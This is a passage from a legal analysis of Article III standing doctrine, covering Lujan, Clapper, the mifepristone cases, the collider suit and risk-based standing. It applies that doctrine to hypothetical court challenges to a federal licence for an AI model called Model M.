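Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Justice David Souter, agreed with Scalia but was less strict. Scalia needed at least one of their votes for his majority. Kennedy wrote that Congress can "define injuries and articulate chains of causation" that create a case where none existed before. But Congress must identify the injury and connect it to the people it allows to sue, which the "any person" clause did not do. Kennedy admitted that asking the two women to buy airline tickets or name a date might seem trivial.

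Justice Harry Blackmun, in a dissent joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, called the demand for concrete plans "an empty formality". He thought a judge could reasonably conclude that Kelly and Skilbred would go again, because they had made these trips before and worked in wildlife preservation. He has a point. If buying a ticket would have cured the problem, standing partly depends on how well a lawyer has prepared her witnesses. But a serious plaintiff can often meet the requirement.

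Blackmun's objection to the ruling on procedures matters more for AI. Congress often controls agencies by telling them what steps to take, not what to decide. If courts will not enforce those steps, he argued, the executive gains power at Congress's expense. If a department ignored the safeguards in an AI licensing law and no outsider had standing to sue, Congress might hold hearings or cut the department's budget, but no court would review the violation.

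### Unnamed members, feared harms and intangible ones

Later cases made the test harder to meet. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Forest Service had approved a timber sale on 238 acres of burnt forest without inviting public comment, relying on a rule that exempted small projects. Environmental groups challenged the sale and the rule. After they settled the dispute over the sale, the Court held 5–4 that they could not keep challenging the rule. As the law firm Faegre Drinker explained in *Supreme Court Decides Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, they needed a specific member whom the rule still threatened. One member had visited many national forests and planned to visit more, but he did not tie any firm plan to a project the rule would cover.

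In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer would have asked whether the rule was realistically likely to hurt some of the groups' hundreds of thousands of members. Scalia replied that relying on a "statistical probability" of this kind would "make a mockery" of earlier cases, as the ABA Journal reported in *Scalia Rejects Standing Based on Affidavit of Frequent Forest Visitor*. The AI safety association therefore has to identify a member whom Model M would hurt, rather than argue that the model is bound to hurt somebody on its membership list. It also cannot rely only on having lost a chance to comment, because the Court held that losing a procedural right is not enough unless the loss affects a concrete interest.

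*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) concerned harm that a plaintiff fears but has not suffered. Lawyers and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners abroad, because they thought the government would pick up their conversations with clients and sources. The Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". It found that this one was not, because it would occur only if officials targeted the plaintiffs' contacts, used this law instead of their other powers, got a special court's approval, succeeded in intercepting the contacts' messages, and caught the plaintiffs' own conversations among them.

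Some of the plaintiffs had paid to travel abroad to talk in person. The Court said they could not "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending. Otherwise, anyone could gain the right to sue by spending money on a precaution. The resident would have the same problem if she stocked a shelter because she feared Model M.

But in a footnote in *Clapper*, the Court acknowledged that it has sometimes found standing where a "substantial risk" of harm led plaintiffs to reasonably spend money on avoiding it. One example is *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), which is close to a challenge to an approval. The government had lifted its restrictions on genetically modified alfalfa, and farmers of conventional alfalfa feared that the modified gene would spread to their crops. They had evidence that growers were planting the modified seed in all the main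 seed-producing areas, which were close together, and that bees carry pollen a long way. The Court held that the farmers had standing, partly because they were already paying for measures to prevent contamination.

The last of these cases, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), tightened the requirement that an injury be concrete. A credit-reporting company had put misleading alerts in the files of 8,185 people, suggesting that they might be on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent the alerts about 1,853 of them to other businesses, according to the case archive Oyez. Only those people had standing to claim damages for the alerts. The Court said that a concrete injury must closely resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Being labelled a possible terrorist to a lender resembles defamation, but an alert that stays in a file does not. The ruling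 leaves less room for Kennedy's idea that Congress can define new injuries, because breaking a statute does not by itself make the resulting harm concrete.

*TransUnion* is less of an obstacle to a suit over an approval than it may appear. *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the Court distinguished damages from orders that prevent future harm, and said that a risk of future harm may support a request for such an order. Someone who challenges Model M's licence asks a court to set it aside rather than to award damages.

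### The 2025 and 2026 decisions

In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers established standing to challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of California rules that required carmakers to produce more electric cars. The rules did not regulate the fuel producers. California argued that demand for electric cars had grown so much that carmakers would keep making them even if the court set the approval aside.

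The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the fuel producers had standing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges should separate predictable reactions from speculative ones, and may use common sense about how markets work. The producers did not need statements from carmakers, who might not want to antagonise their regulator, and even one extra dollar of revenue would count as redress. The best evidence came from California, on the opposing side, which had estimated that its rules would reduce demand for gasoline by more than $10 billion in 2030.

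Under this reasoning, Model M's challengers would not need the developer's help to show what it would do with or without a licence. If Commerce's risk assessment predicted that Model M would lead to more cyberattacks, the department would struggle to dismiss that as guesswork. Kavanaugh also thought it odd for officials to defend a rule while insisting that it had no effect. A judge might likewise question why Commerce licenses models if it claimed that cancelling Model M's licence would make nobody safer.

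The analogy is imperfect, because California meant its rules to reduce fuel use, which made that effect easy to predict, while Commerce would not license a model in order to help hackers. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that the Court had been more lenient with the fuel industry than with poorer plaintiffs. In *Warth v. Seldin* (1975), people on low incomes challenged a town's ban on most multifamily housing and lost because they could not show that, without the ban, anyone would build homes they could afford. Kavanaugh denied any double standard. But if Jackson is right, judges will be readier to make assumptions in favour of a business that loses money because of Model M than in favour of the resident.

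*Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026) made standing much easier to establish for candidates who challenge vote-counting rules. A congressman challenged an Illinois law under which officials count postal ballots that arrive up to two weeks after election day. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, held that a candidate may challenge the rules for counting votes in his own election whether or not they hurt his chances. Lee, in *Court holds that all candidates can challenge rules governing vote counting*, called the opinion "surprisingly sweeping". The decision won't help the resident much, because Roberts relied on the difference between candidates and the general public.

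The separate opinions are more useful to her. Justice Barrett, joined by Justice Kagan, would have relied on the money the congressman spent on poll watchers, and compared him to the alfalfa farmers. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought he was paying to avoid a purely speculative harm. But every justice wrote or joined an opinion that used "substantial risk" about future harm. Barrett and Jackson also used "certainly impending", so a careful challenger would try to meet both standards.

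### Two affidavits

Suppose the resident swears this statement:

> I live in Dayton, Ohio, with my two children. I have read a lot about artificial intelligence, and I believe Model M could help someone start a pandemic or shut down the power grid. Many scientists agree with me. The Commerce Department did not test the model properly before approving it. I use the internet every day and expect to come across Model M at some point. I am so worried that I have bought a generator and a three-month supply of food.

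It would almost certainly fail. Her reading and her concern are the kind of special interest that was not enough to give the Sierra Club standing. Her complaint about testing may be correct, but it concerns whether the licence was lawful, not whether the licence injures her. Coming across Model M "at some point" is no better than Skilbred's plan to return to Sri Lanka. After *Clapper*, the generator does not count as an injury unless she first shows a substantial risk. A pandemic would certainly be a concrete injury, but she gives no facts about how likely it is, how soon it might happen or what difference Model M would make. Litigation over a particle collider raised the separate problem of how small a chance of catastrophe can count.

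The association would gain nothing by collecting ten thousand statements like hers. It would do better to find one member with a smaller and more provable problem. Say that a member in Dayton owns a dental practice and keeps patients' records on her own server. Her affidavit should include:

- the name of the software on the server, and a test in which Model M broke into that software, preferably one run by the developer or the department
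- evidence that criminals are likely to try it, such as attacks on similar practices soon after the release of an earlier model
- bills for extra security monitoring that she pays for because of Model M and would not otherwise need
- evidence that models already on the market cannot carry out the same attack, so that withdrawing Model M would reduce the risk or let her stop paying.

She should own the practice, because an employee could not claim her employer's costs as her own. Her case is stronger if she pays a monthly fee than if she made a single purchase, because setting the licence aside could end future payments but would not refund past ones. The last item would probably be the hardest to prove if several companies are releasing models of similar ability. She may also struggle to get the test results if Commerce keeps its review confidential.

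The dentist, who has standing because of her security bill, need not limit her arguments to that bill. In *Sierra Club v. Morton*, the Supreme Court said that a plaintiff who has standing may argue the public interest in support of a claim that an agency has broken its statute. If the licensing law required Commerce to consider the risk of a pandemic and it had not, the dentist could raise that failure, even though fear of a pandemic did not give the mother standing.

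## The mifepristone cases: doctors, advocacy groups and states against a drug approval

The dentist would not have to use Model M. The plaintiffs in the closest precedent for her case, *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), were in a similar position. They were doctors and medical associations who opposed abortion and wanted the FDA to restrict mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies. They did not make, sell, prescribe or take the drug. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing.

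The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000 for the first seven weeks of pregnancy. Only doctors or people they supervised could prescribe it, each patient had to see a doctor in person three times, and prescribers had to report serious complications. In 2016 the agency extended the limit to ten weeks, let nurse practitioners prescribe the drug, cut the required visits to one and required prescribers to report only deaths. In 2021, after patients had used the drug without a visit during the pandemic, it stopped enforcing the remaining visit requirement, so providers could send the pills by post.

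Four associations and several doctors sued under the APA in 2022. In April 2023 a federal judge in Texas in effect ordered the drug, approved in 2000, off the market. The Supreme Court suspended his order during the appeals, so sales continued. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, then held that the plaintiffs had probably challenged the original approval too late, but that their challenge to the 2016 and 2021 changes would probably succeed. Only the challenge to those changes reached the Supreme Court.

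### The doctors' consciences and their time

The doctors argued that looser rules would cause more complications and send some patients to their emergency rooms, where the doctors would have to complete abortions against their beliefs. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the Court, accepted that this would be a real injury. But federal law lets doctors refuse to take part in an abortion, even in an emergency, and protects them from punishment for refusing. The plaintiffs could not name one doctor whose refusal a hospital had overruled since 2000. Some of their sworn statements described patients with complications, but none explained how the treatment had violated the doctor's conscience and why the doctor could not have refused.

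The doctors also said that treating these patients would leave them less time for others and might expose them to more lawsuits and higher insurance costs. They had little evidence, and none could point to a past lawsuit or a higher premium that had resulted from treating such a patient.

Better evidence would probably not have given the doctors standing. Kavanaugh wrote that a causal link can be too speculative, when nobody can predict how other people will react, or too attenuated, when the injury is too remote from the government's decision to count even if it is predictable. Raising a speed limit from 65 to 80 miles an hour may well cause more crashes, but having to treat the victims does not entitle an emergency doctor to challenge the new limit. Similarly, a firefighter cannot challenge a looser building code. Almost every drug has side effects, so the doctors' argument would have let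 any doctor challenge almost any drug approval.

It is hard to say where a predictable effect becomes too remote, and Kavanaugh accepted that causation can be a "question of degree". A year later he let fuel producers challenge rules for carmakers, although their lost sales were also an indirect effect. The producers had figures for those losses, and courts are used to hearing from businesses that lose sales because of how the government regulates someone else. In the mifepristone case Kavanaugh had listed other familiar plaintiffs, including a regulated firm's suppliers and customers, users of a public forest, and neighbouring property owners.

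Suppose a woman runs a helpline for victims of online fraud and expects more calls once Model M is on sale. She may well be right, but she is like the emergency doctor. The dentist is more like the patient, because she fears an attack on her own server.

### The associations' spending and *Havens Realty*

The associations also claimed organisational standing. They had studied mifepristone, petitioned the FDA and campaigned to inform the public, which left them less money for other work. They relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), which many lower courts had read to mean that a group is injured when it diverts resources to counteract a defendant's actions.

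In *Havens*, the owner of two apartment complexes in Virginia had falsely told black people that it had no vacancies. One of them worked for HOME, a fair housing group that campaigned against discrimination but also helped people on low and moderate incomes find housing. The Court let HOME sue because the lies made it harder to run that service. Kavanaugh compared HOME to a retailer that sues a manufacturer for supplying defective goods. He read the decision as based on that interference, and wrote that a group whose only injury is its spending "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning. Otherwise, he wrote, every organisation in America could challenge almost any federal policy after spending a dollar to oppose it.

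The AI safety association therefore would not gain standing by spending $2 million on testing Model M, writing to Commerce and warning the public. This would be true even if its research were good and it had cancelled its other projects to pay for the work.

The association would have a stronger case if it ran a service that Model M disrupted. This would be so if it operated the fraud helpline and scammers used Model M to flood the line with fake calls, so that real victims could not get through. That looks more like what happened to HOME. The association's case would still be harder than HOME's, because Havens Realty told the lies itself, whereas Commerce would only have licensed a model that others misused. Kavanaugh also called *Havens* "an unusual case" and said the Court had been careful not to extend it.

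A group can also be injured if it is denied information that a law entitles it to. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue over information that they said campaign finance law required a lobbying group to disclose. The medical associations complained that the FDA was not collecting and sharing enough safety data, but they did not identify a law that required the agency to give them the data on request. If the AI licensing statute required Commerce to publish a summary of each model's safety tests, and Commerce published nothing about Model M, the association would have a much better claim. But as in the FOIA suit over the secret framework, the association might be entitled only to the summary, not to an order cancelling the licence.

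The association's other route is to sue on behalf of its members. It would have to show that at least one member could sue alone, that the subject is relevant to its purpose, and that the members do not need to take part individually. Justice Clarence Thomas joined Kavanaugh's opinion but wrote separately that the Court should reconsider associational standing in a future case. He doubted that a court can remedy an injury to someone who is not a party to the suit, and he objected that an association with tens of millions of members can sue because one of them is injured. No other justice joined his separate opinion. Even so, the AI safety association could easily protect itself by naming the dentist as a plaintiff too. If she has standing, the suit can go ahead even if the association's own claim fails.

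### If these plaintiffs cannot sue, can anyone?

In 2023 the Fifth Circuit found serious faults in the FDA's reasoning. A federal judge in Louisiana later summarised them in a ruling included in the *Appendix to Application to Stay the Judgment* (2026), filed with the Supreme Court by Danco Laboratories, which distributes the brand-name drug. In 2016 the FDA had changed the drug's time limit, visits, doses, reporting rules and who could prescribe it, all at once. The agency agreed that the combined effect of these changes was an important question, but none of the studies it relied on had examined them together, and it neither considered that effect nor explained why it had not.

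The appeals court also criticised the 2021 decision because the FDA had relied heavily on the lack of reported complications, even though in 2016 it had stopped requiring prescribers to report any complication except death.

Because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the Supreme Court never considered whether these criticisms were right. Kavanaugh did address the objection that if these doctors could not sue, perhaps nobody could, and the FDA could ignore the law. He replied that it was not clear that nobody else could sue, and that even if nobody could, the Court had long refused to treat that as a reason to find standing. He added that the Constitution leaves some disputes to politics, and that the doctors could take their concerns to the President, Congress, the FDA or their fellow citizens.

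This follows from earlier cases, but Justice Blackmun's objection in *Lujan* applies here too. He argued that the executive gains power if no court will enforce the steps that Congress requires. Political pressure is also a poor substitute for court enforcement when the agency keeps its review confidential, because voters who could not read Model M's safety assessment would struggle to object to a mistake in it.

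### What a state can claim

After the doctors lost, several states continued the litigation over mifepristone. A state may be able to show injuries that a doctor cannot. The most helpful precedent for a state is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a challenge to the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Massachusetts owned a substantial part of its coastline, and rising seas had begun to submerge it. The Court held, five to four, that this was a concrete injury to the state as a landowner, even though climate change affects everyone.

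The agency objected that American cars produced a small share of the world's emissions, and that growth in China and India would probably cancel out any reduction. Justice John Paul Stevens answered that regulators usually deal with large problems in steps, and that slowing the damage would be enough. A state challenging Model M could quote this if Commerce pointed out that other dangerous models would stay on the market. The comparison is imperfect, because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming, while a tenth model that can carry out the same cyberattack may add very little to the danger from the other nine.

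Stevens also wrote that Massachusetts was entitled to "special solicitude" in the standing analysis, because Congress had created a right to challenge the agency's refusal in court and because states have given up the powers an independent country would use to protect its territory. Massachusetts cannot invade Rhode Island to make it cut emissions, or sign an emissions treaty with China. It is unclear how much special solicitude helps a state establish standing. Chief Justice Roberts said in dissent that it had no basis in earlier cases, and in 2023 Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that lower courts stop using it, so a careful state would not rely on it.

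A state also cannot sue the federal government simply on behalf of its residents. In *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923), Massachusetts challenged federal grants for the health of mothers and babies. The Court held that a state cannot sue to protect its citizens from a federal statute, because the federal government represents those citizens too. The majority in *Massachusetts v. EPA* said in a footnote that a state may still assert its own rights under federal law. But in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Court repeated the *Mellon* rule and refused to let Texas argue that an adoption law discriminated against some of its residents. A state that complained only that Model M endangered ten million of its people would probably lose, because it needs an injury to its own property, budget or laws.

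Most states will first argue that they have standing because the approval hurts their budgets, but *United States v. Texas* (2023) limits that argument. Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest first, saying they would have to spend more on prisons and public services because of people who were not arrested. The Court accepted that such costs are an injury, but held that the states lacked standing because courts do not traditionally order the government to arrest or prosecute more people. It added in a footnote that federal policies often affect state budgets indirectly, and that a state's claim to standing is weaker when it rests only on such effects.

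The main holding should not block a challenge to Model M's licence, because the state would be asking a court to cancel a permission, not to order an arrest. It would be a more serious obstacle to a suit like the one over GPT-5.6, where the plaintiff wants Commerce to use its enforcement powers. The footnote is a problem for both suits, because a model's approval could raise a state's costs in dozens of indirect ways.

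### *Louisiana v. FDA*

In 2023 the FDA formally removed the rule that patients must receive mifepristone in person. Louisiana, which bans almost all abortions, sued to challenge that change in October 2025. Its co-plaintiff, Rosalie Markezich, alleges that her then boyfriend used her email address to order the pills from a doctor in California and pressured her into taking them.

The district judge, David Joseph, ruled on 7 April 2026 that Louisiana had standing and would probably win. The FDA had nearly conceded the second point in a letter the previous September, in which its commissioner and the health secretary admitted a "lack of adequate consideration" behind the earlier decisions and promised a review. Joseph therefore paused the lawsuit until the agency finished the review, and left the 2023 change in force. Louisiana appealed, and on 1 May three judges of the Fifth Circuit suspended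 the change nationwide.

Both courts accepted that the FDA had interfered with Louisiana's power to enforce its own laws. Providers elsewhere were responsible for nearly 1,000 illegal abortions a month in the state. The FDA argued that it had only made Louisiana's abortion ban harder to police. The federal appeals court for the western states had accepted a similar argument in 2024, when Idaho tried to challenge the same change. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit, replied that the FDA had done more than increase crime or the cost of fighting it. In his view, the Biden administration had removed the rule partly so that providers could reach women in states that restrict abortion.

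The courts also accepted that Louisiana had lost money. In 2025 its Medicaid programme, which pays for poorer residents' health care, spent $92,000 on emergency treatment for two women who had taken pills from out of state. More such bills were likely, since between 2.9% and 4.6% of patients go to an emergency room even when they have received the drug in person, according to the FDA's label. Duncan said the doctors' case was different because they had no proof of their costs, while Louisiana had "hard evidence".

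That deals with only one of Kavanaugh's two reasons for rejecting the doctors' claim. Besides finding that they lacked evidence, he wrote that the cost of treating other people's complications is too remote from a drug's approval. It is not obvious why a state can sue over paying for that treatment if a doctor cannot sue over providing it. Louisiana also had to show that the change increased its costs. Joseph admitted that other causes might matter more, including laws in other states that shield doctors who mail the pills, but he thought it enough that the FDA had made the problem worse.

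On 14 May, in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026), the Supreme Court suspended the Fifth Circuit's order during the appeal, so providers could keep mailing the pills. The majority gave no reasons. Justices Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented, but neither discussed standing, so it is unclear whether the majority doubted Louisiana's right to sue or had some other objection. Alito did point out that Louisiana might gain little from winning, because the FDA could bring back the in-person rule and then decline to enforce it, as it had in 2021. The agency would have a plausible argument under *Heckler v. Chaney* that no court could review that choice.

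On 9 September an entirely new panel took up the full appeal, according to Law360's *Same Circuit, New Panel For 5th Circ. Abortion Pill Clash*. The May order does not bind these judges. They pressed Louisiana on whether it can hold the FDA legally responsible for pills that other people mail into the state (Mckendry, 2026, *Louisiana presses abortion-pill challenge before Fifth Circuit*), which is the question on which the doctors lost.

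Three other states, Missouri, Idaho and Kansas, have their own case in a federal court in Missouri and cited the May order to support their standing, according to *3 States Say 5th Circuit Ruling In Mifepristone Case Supports Arguments* (Mealey's, 2026). In August, a judge in Texas paused a suit that seeks to revoke the drug's approval altogether and put off hearing it until December, according to *Federal judge pauses mifepristone case until after elections* (Moseley-Morris, 2026).

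None of these rulings settles whether Markezich could have sued alone. Both courts found that Louisiana had standing, and one plaintiff with standing is enough, so they did not consider hers. A ruling on her standing would have been useful for AI cases, because she says that another person used an approved product to harm her, and many of Model M's victims would say the same.

### The state's case against Model M

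Suppose that, a few months after Commerce licenses Model M, a criminal gang uses it to break into the computers a state uses to pay unemployment benefits. The state spends $3 million restoring the system. Its police investigate hundreds of related frauds, and its Medicaid programme pays to treat residents who fell ill when the same gang shut down a private hospital.

The state should build its case on the $3 million repair bill. The attack damaged the state's own property, as the sea damaged the Massachusetts coast, so its injury does not depend on an injury to somebody else. The Medicaid payments are more like Louisiana's $92,000, and a claim based on them could fail if other courts think such costs are too remote. The police costs are weaker still, since even Duncan, who ruled for Louisiana, said that its injury went beyond the cost of dealing with more crime.

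Besides the repair bill, the state would need evidence that another attack is likely, because cancelling the licence cannot undo the first one. It could show that it still runs similar software, that the gang is still active and that Model M can break into the repaired system in a test. It would also need an investigator's report linking the first attack to Model M, and some reason to think that the gang could not have done as well with another model. If no attack had happened yet, the state, like the dentist, could claim the cost of new defences only if it first showed a substantial risk.

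Louisiana's argument about its own laws would be harder to use against Model M's licence. Most states ban hacking, and Model M might help people to break those bans, but Commerce would not have licensed it for that purpose. The argument would suit a state whose own AI safety law prohibited the release of models like Model M. If Commerce claimed that its licence overrode that law, the state could say that a federal agency had stopped it from enforcing its legal code. Wyoming established standing on similar grounds in 2008, after a federal agency refused to recognise a state procedure for restoring the gun rights of people with certain convictions. Passing such a law before the licence is granted may help a state's case for standing more than any amount of spending afterwards.

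## The Large Hadron Collider suit: a small chance of catastrophe as an injury

The resident of Dayton fears that Model M will help cause a disaster that kills her and almost everyone else. Unlike the state, she has no repair bill. The closest precedent for her complaint is a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider.

In March 2008 two Hawaii residents, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider from starting up. The collider is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets on the French-Swiss border, in which CERN, the European nuclear research organisation, planned to smash subatomic particles together. Sancho and Wagner thought the collisions might turn the Earth into a strangelet, a lump of exotic matter, create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet, or set off a runaway reaction through particles called magnetic monopoles. They acknowledged that there were competing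 theories. A CERN safety group had found "no basis for any concerns".

To sue in the United States, the plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and had a non-voting observer on CERN's council. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that this was too little money and too little control to count as major federal action. She dismissed the case without considering standing.

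The government had also argued that the men lacked standing. It said the harm was not personal to Sancho because the collider would have to destroy the entire world to affect him, as Ashley Tan recounts on a Michigan law review's website. In a 2009 brief from the Atlantic Legal Foundation, physicists including two Nobel laureates told the appeals court that the men had shown no particular injury.

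The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, did rule on standing in *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), when the collider was already running. It held that an injury requires a "credible threat of harm" and that Wagner had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences". Even if he had shown an injury, the US government had not caused it and could not prevent it, because CERN owned and ran the collider. Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit. The judges wrote that "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth", was in no way attributable to the missing environmental study.

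The point about CERN would not help the Commerce Department much, because Commerce controls whether the developer may release Model M. The court's reasoning on injury could hurt the resident's case more, but it is brief. The judges did not say how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a credible threat, and they did not adopt the government's argument that a harm to the whole world is not personal. They also chose not to publish the ruling as a precedent, so it does not bind later courts.

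### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

In 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI safety, brought a case closer to the resident's. He sued OpenAI, not an agency, under state laws on public nuisance and defective products. He wanted a judge to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could show it had adequate safeguards. In his complaint, he described warnings about advanced AI from experts and OpenAI's leaders.

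In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed Hunt's complaint for lack of standing. She quoted a series of his allegations, such as that AI could disrupt professional jobs and might misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and italicized the words "could", "may" and "potential". She found these harms too speculative, and said Hunt had not shown that they would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii.

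Hunt argued that his expertise and years of advocacy set him apart, and cited Hawaii decisions that he said accepted such grounds. Otake answered that the federal test is stricter, and cited a 1988 appeals court ruling that a man's "computer expertise" did not entitle him to sue.

Otake also doubted that an order against OpenAI would protect anyone while other companies offered comparable systems in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where it was enough that a ruling would slow the damage. Otake replied that Congress had authorised the challenge there and given the plaintiff a procedural right, which relaxes the test. An AI licensing statute might do the same, so this part of her ruling is less of a threat to a suit over Model M's licence. Otake allowed Hunt to file an amended complaint, which he did, and on 9 October a judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Law360's *Judge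 Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

### How a risk of 1 in 200,000 was enough

Neither Wagner nor Hunt gave the court a reliable number. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, gave a court one in 2006 and established standing on a very small risk. It was challenging an Environmental Protection Agency rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A treaty banned the pesticide from 2005 except for critical uses, and NRDC thought the agency had allowed too much of it. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. NRDC's expert predicted more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers.

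The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, was not persuaded in its first ruling, in March 2006. The judges divided ten deaths by 293 million Americans and by the 145 years that the expert's model covered, which gave each person a 1 in 4.2 billion chance of death per year. The pesticide industry's expert calculated that even if NRDC's 490,000 members would otherwise live forever, about 12,000 years would pass before one of them died because of the rule.

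Five months later the same judges withdrew that ruling. The agency's expert, who had built the model both sides used, had told them that a lifetime risk made more sense than an annual one. The lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 by the industry's estimate and 1 in 129,000 by the agency's. In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the judges held that this risk was enough for NRDC to sue, because it implied that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer. NRDC still lost, because the international decisions it accused the agency of violating were not law that an American court could enforce.

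Both rulings used the same expert forecast, but in the second the judges counted cancers instead of deaths and measured the risk over a lifetime instead of a year. Leiter (2008), a law professor, criticised the court's arithmetic as only "superficially objective". Her criticism is fair, because the choice of unit determined whether the risk was trivial or sufficient. The judges declined to say whether courts should measure risk in numbers at all.

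### The tyre-pressure case

A year later, a different panel of the same court was much less receptive. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, challenged a federal rule on warning lights for under-inflated car tyres. It argued that the rule was too weak, and that some of its members would be hurt in crashes that a stricter rule would prevent.

Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge, wrote the court's opinion in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). He wrote that nobody could say which drivers would crash or when, and that adding up 130,000 remote possibilities did not make any of them less remote. If a slightly higher risk were enough to sue, "virtually any citizen" could challenge virtually any agency decision. He thought such disputes belonged to the elected branches, since Congress could question the agency, cut its budget or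 let injured drivers sue carmakers.

Kavanaugh would have rejected the claim based on the Supreme Court's cases alone, but his own court's earlier decisions, including the one on methyl bromide, bound him. He read them as requiring that the agency's decision substantially increase the risk of harm and that the resulting risk be substantial. He gave no figure for "substantial" but said courts must read it very strictly, and he asked Public Citizen for more evidence.

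Public Citizen's statistician estimated that one feature of the rule raised each member's lifetime risk of death by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000. Across 130,000 members, that implied about two to eleven deaths. The added risk of death was at least twice the cancer risk that had been enough to give NRDC standing. Public Citizen still lost in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008) because the D.C. Circuit judges did not trust the numbers. The statistician had included recalled tyres, which usually fail because of defects rather than low pressure. He had also counted the cars in which the group's preferred standard would trigger the warning sooner, but ignored the 39% in which it would trigger the warning later.

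Judge David Sentelle, who agreed only with the result, objected to the whole probabilistic approach. He had written in 2007 that if a group's members face no more risk than the general public, the matter is for the legislature.

### Separate accidents and a single catastrophe

Suppose the AI safety association has 490,000 members and Model M gives each a 1 in 200,000 chance of being harmed. That risk could come from separate accidents that strike members independently, as skin cancer does, or from one catastrophe that strikes everyone at once.

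| | Separate accidents | One catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's risk | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected number of members harmed | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Chance that at least one member is harmed | 91% | 0.0005% |

The expected number of members harmed is 490,000 divided by 200,000, or 2.45, in both cases. With separate accidents, the chance that every member escapes harm is 199,999/200,000 raised to the power of 490,000, or about 9%, so there is about a 91% chance that at least one is harmed. With a catastrophe, either all 490,000 members are harmed or none is, and the chance that none is harmed is 99.9995%. In that case, 2.45 is the average of 0 and 490,000, weighted by their probabilities.

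No court seems to have had to choose between these figures for a catastrophe. The judges in the methyl bromide case relied on the expected number and treated it as a prediction that some members would get cancer. That is reasonable for separate cancers, but it would be a mistake for a catastrophe, where by far the most likely outcome is that nobody is harmed. Kavanaugh looked at each member's own risk, which is the same in both columns, so having more members would not help an association under his approach.

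Under *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, an association must also name a specific member whom the decision threatens, which makes the 91% figure less useful. The requirement casts doubt on the methyl bromide ruling, because NRDC could not have known which members would get cancer. An association suing over a risk of catastrophe could name any member, but that member would still have only a 1 in 200,000 chance of being harmed.

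### Should expected harm count?

A grave enough harm might make up for a low probability. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this idea in *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996). The plaintiffs wanted the Forest Service to allow more logging in a Montana forest, partly because dead trees were raising the risk of a devastating wildfire. The court held that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff needs to show. Because the Forest Service had itself compared the fire risks of its options, the judges were reluctant to call the difference trivial. If Commerce had to assess catastrophic risk before licensing Model M, the resident could likewise argue that the risk was not trivial. However, the court stressed that the plaintiffs' members hiked and camped close to the potential fire.

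Jonathan Nash goes further in *Standing's expected value* (2013), arguing that any loss with a positive expected value is an injury in fact. If the government destroys an investment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth $1 million, it has cost the owner $100. Using the government's own figures for the value of a life, Nash prices a 1 in 100,000 risk of death at $60. At that rate, a 1 in 200,000 risk of dying because of Model M would cost the resident $30. It would be odd if a company could sue over one dollar of revenue, as the fuel producers' case implies, but a person could not sue over a risk to her life that she would pay $30 to avoid.

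Nash argues that judges can do these sums because they already estimate probabilities when they set bail or decide whether to grant an injunction, and they would only have to decide whether the expected loss was above zero. That test is easy to apply but also very easy to pass, since almost any safety rule leaves somebody at slightly more risk than a stricter one would. His theory therefore invites the flood of lawsuits that worried Kavanaugh. In 2003 an appeals court in New York let a consumer challenge rules on cattle that might carry mad cow disease. A dissenting judge objected that, by the same logic, any citizen could sue NASA for doing too little about meteorites. Sand, in *Standing Uncertainty* (2015), makes the more modest proposal that expected value should inform the "substantial risk" test the Supreme Court mentioned in *Clapper*.

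Even if courts adopted Nash's theory, the risk to everyone else would not strengthen the resident's claim of injury. A plaintiff has to show harm to herself, and Nash's figures value her life at about $6 million whether or not everyone else dies too.
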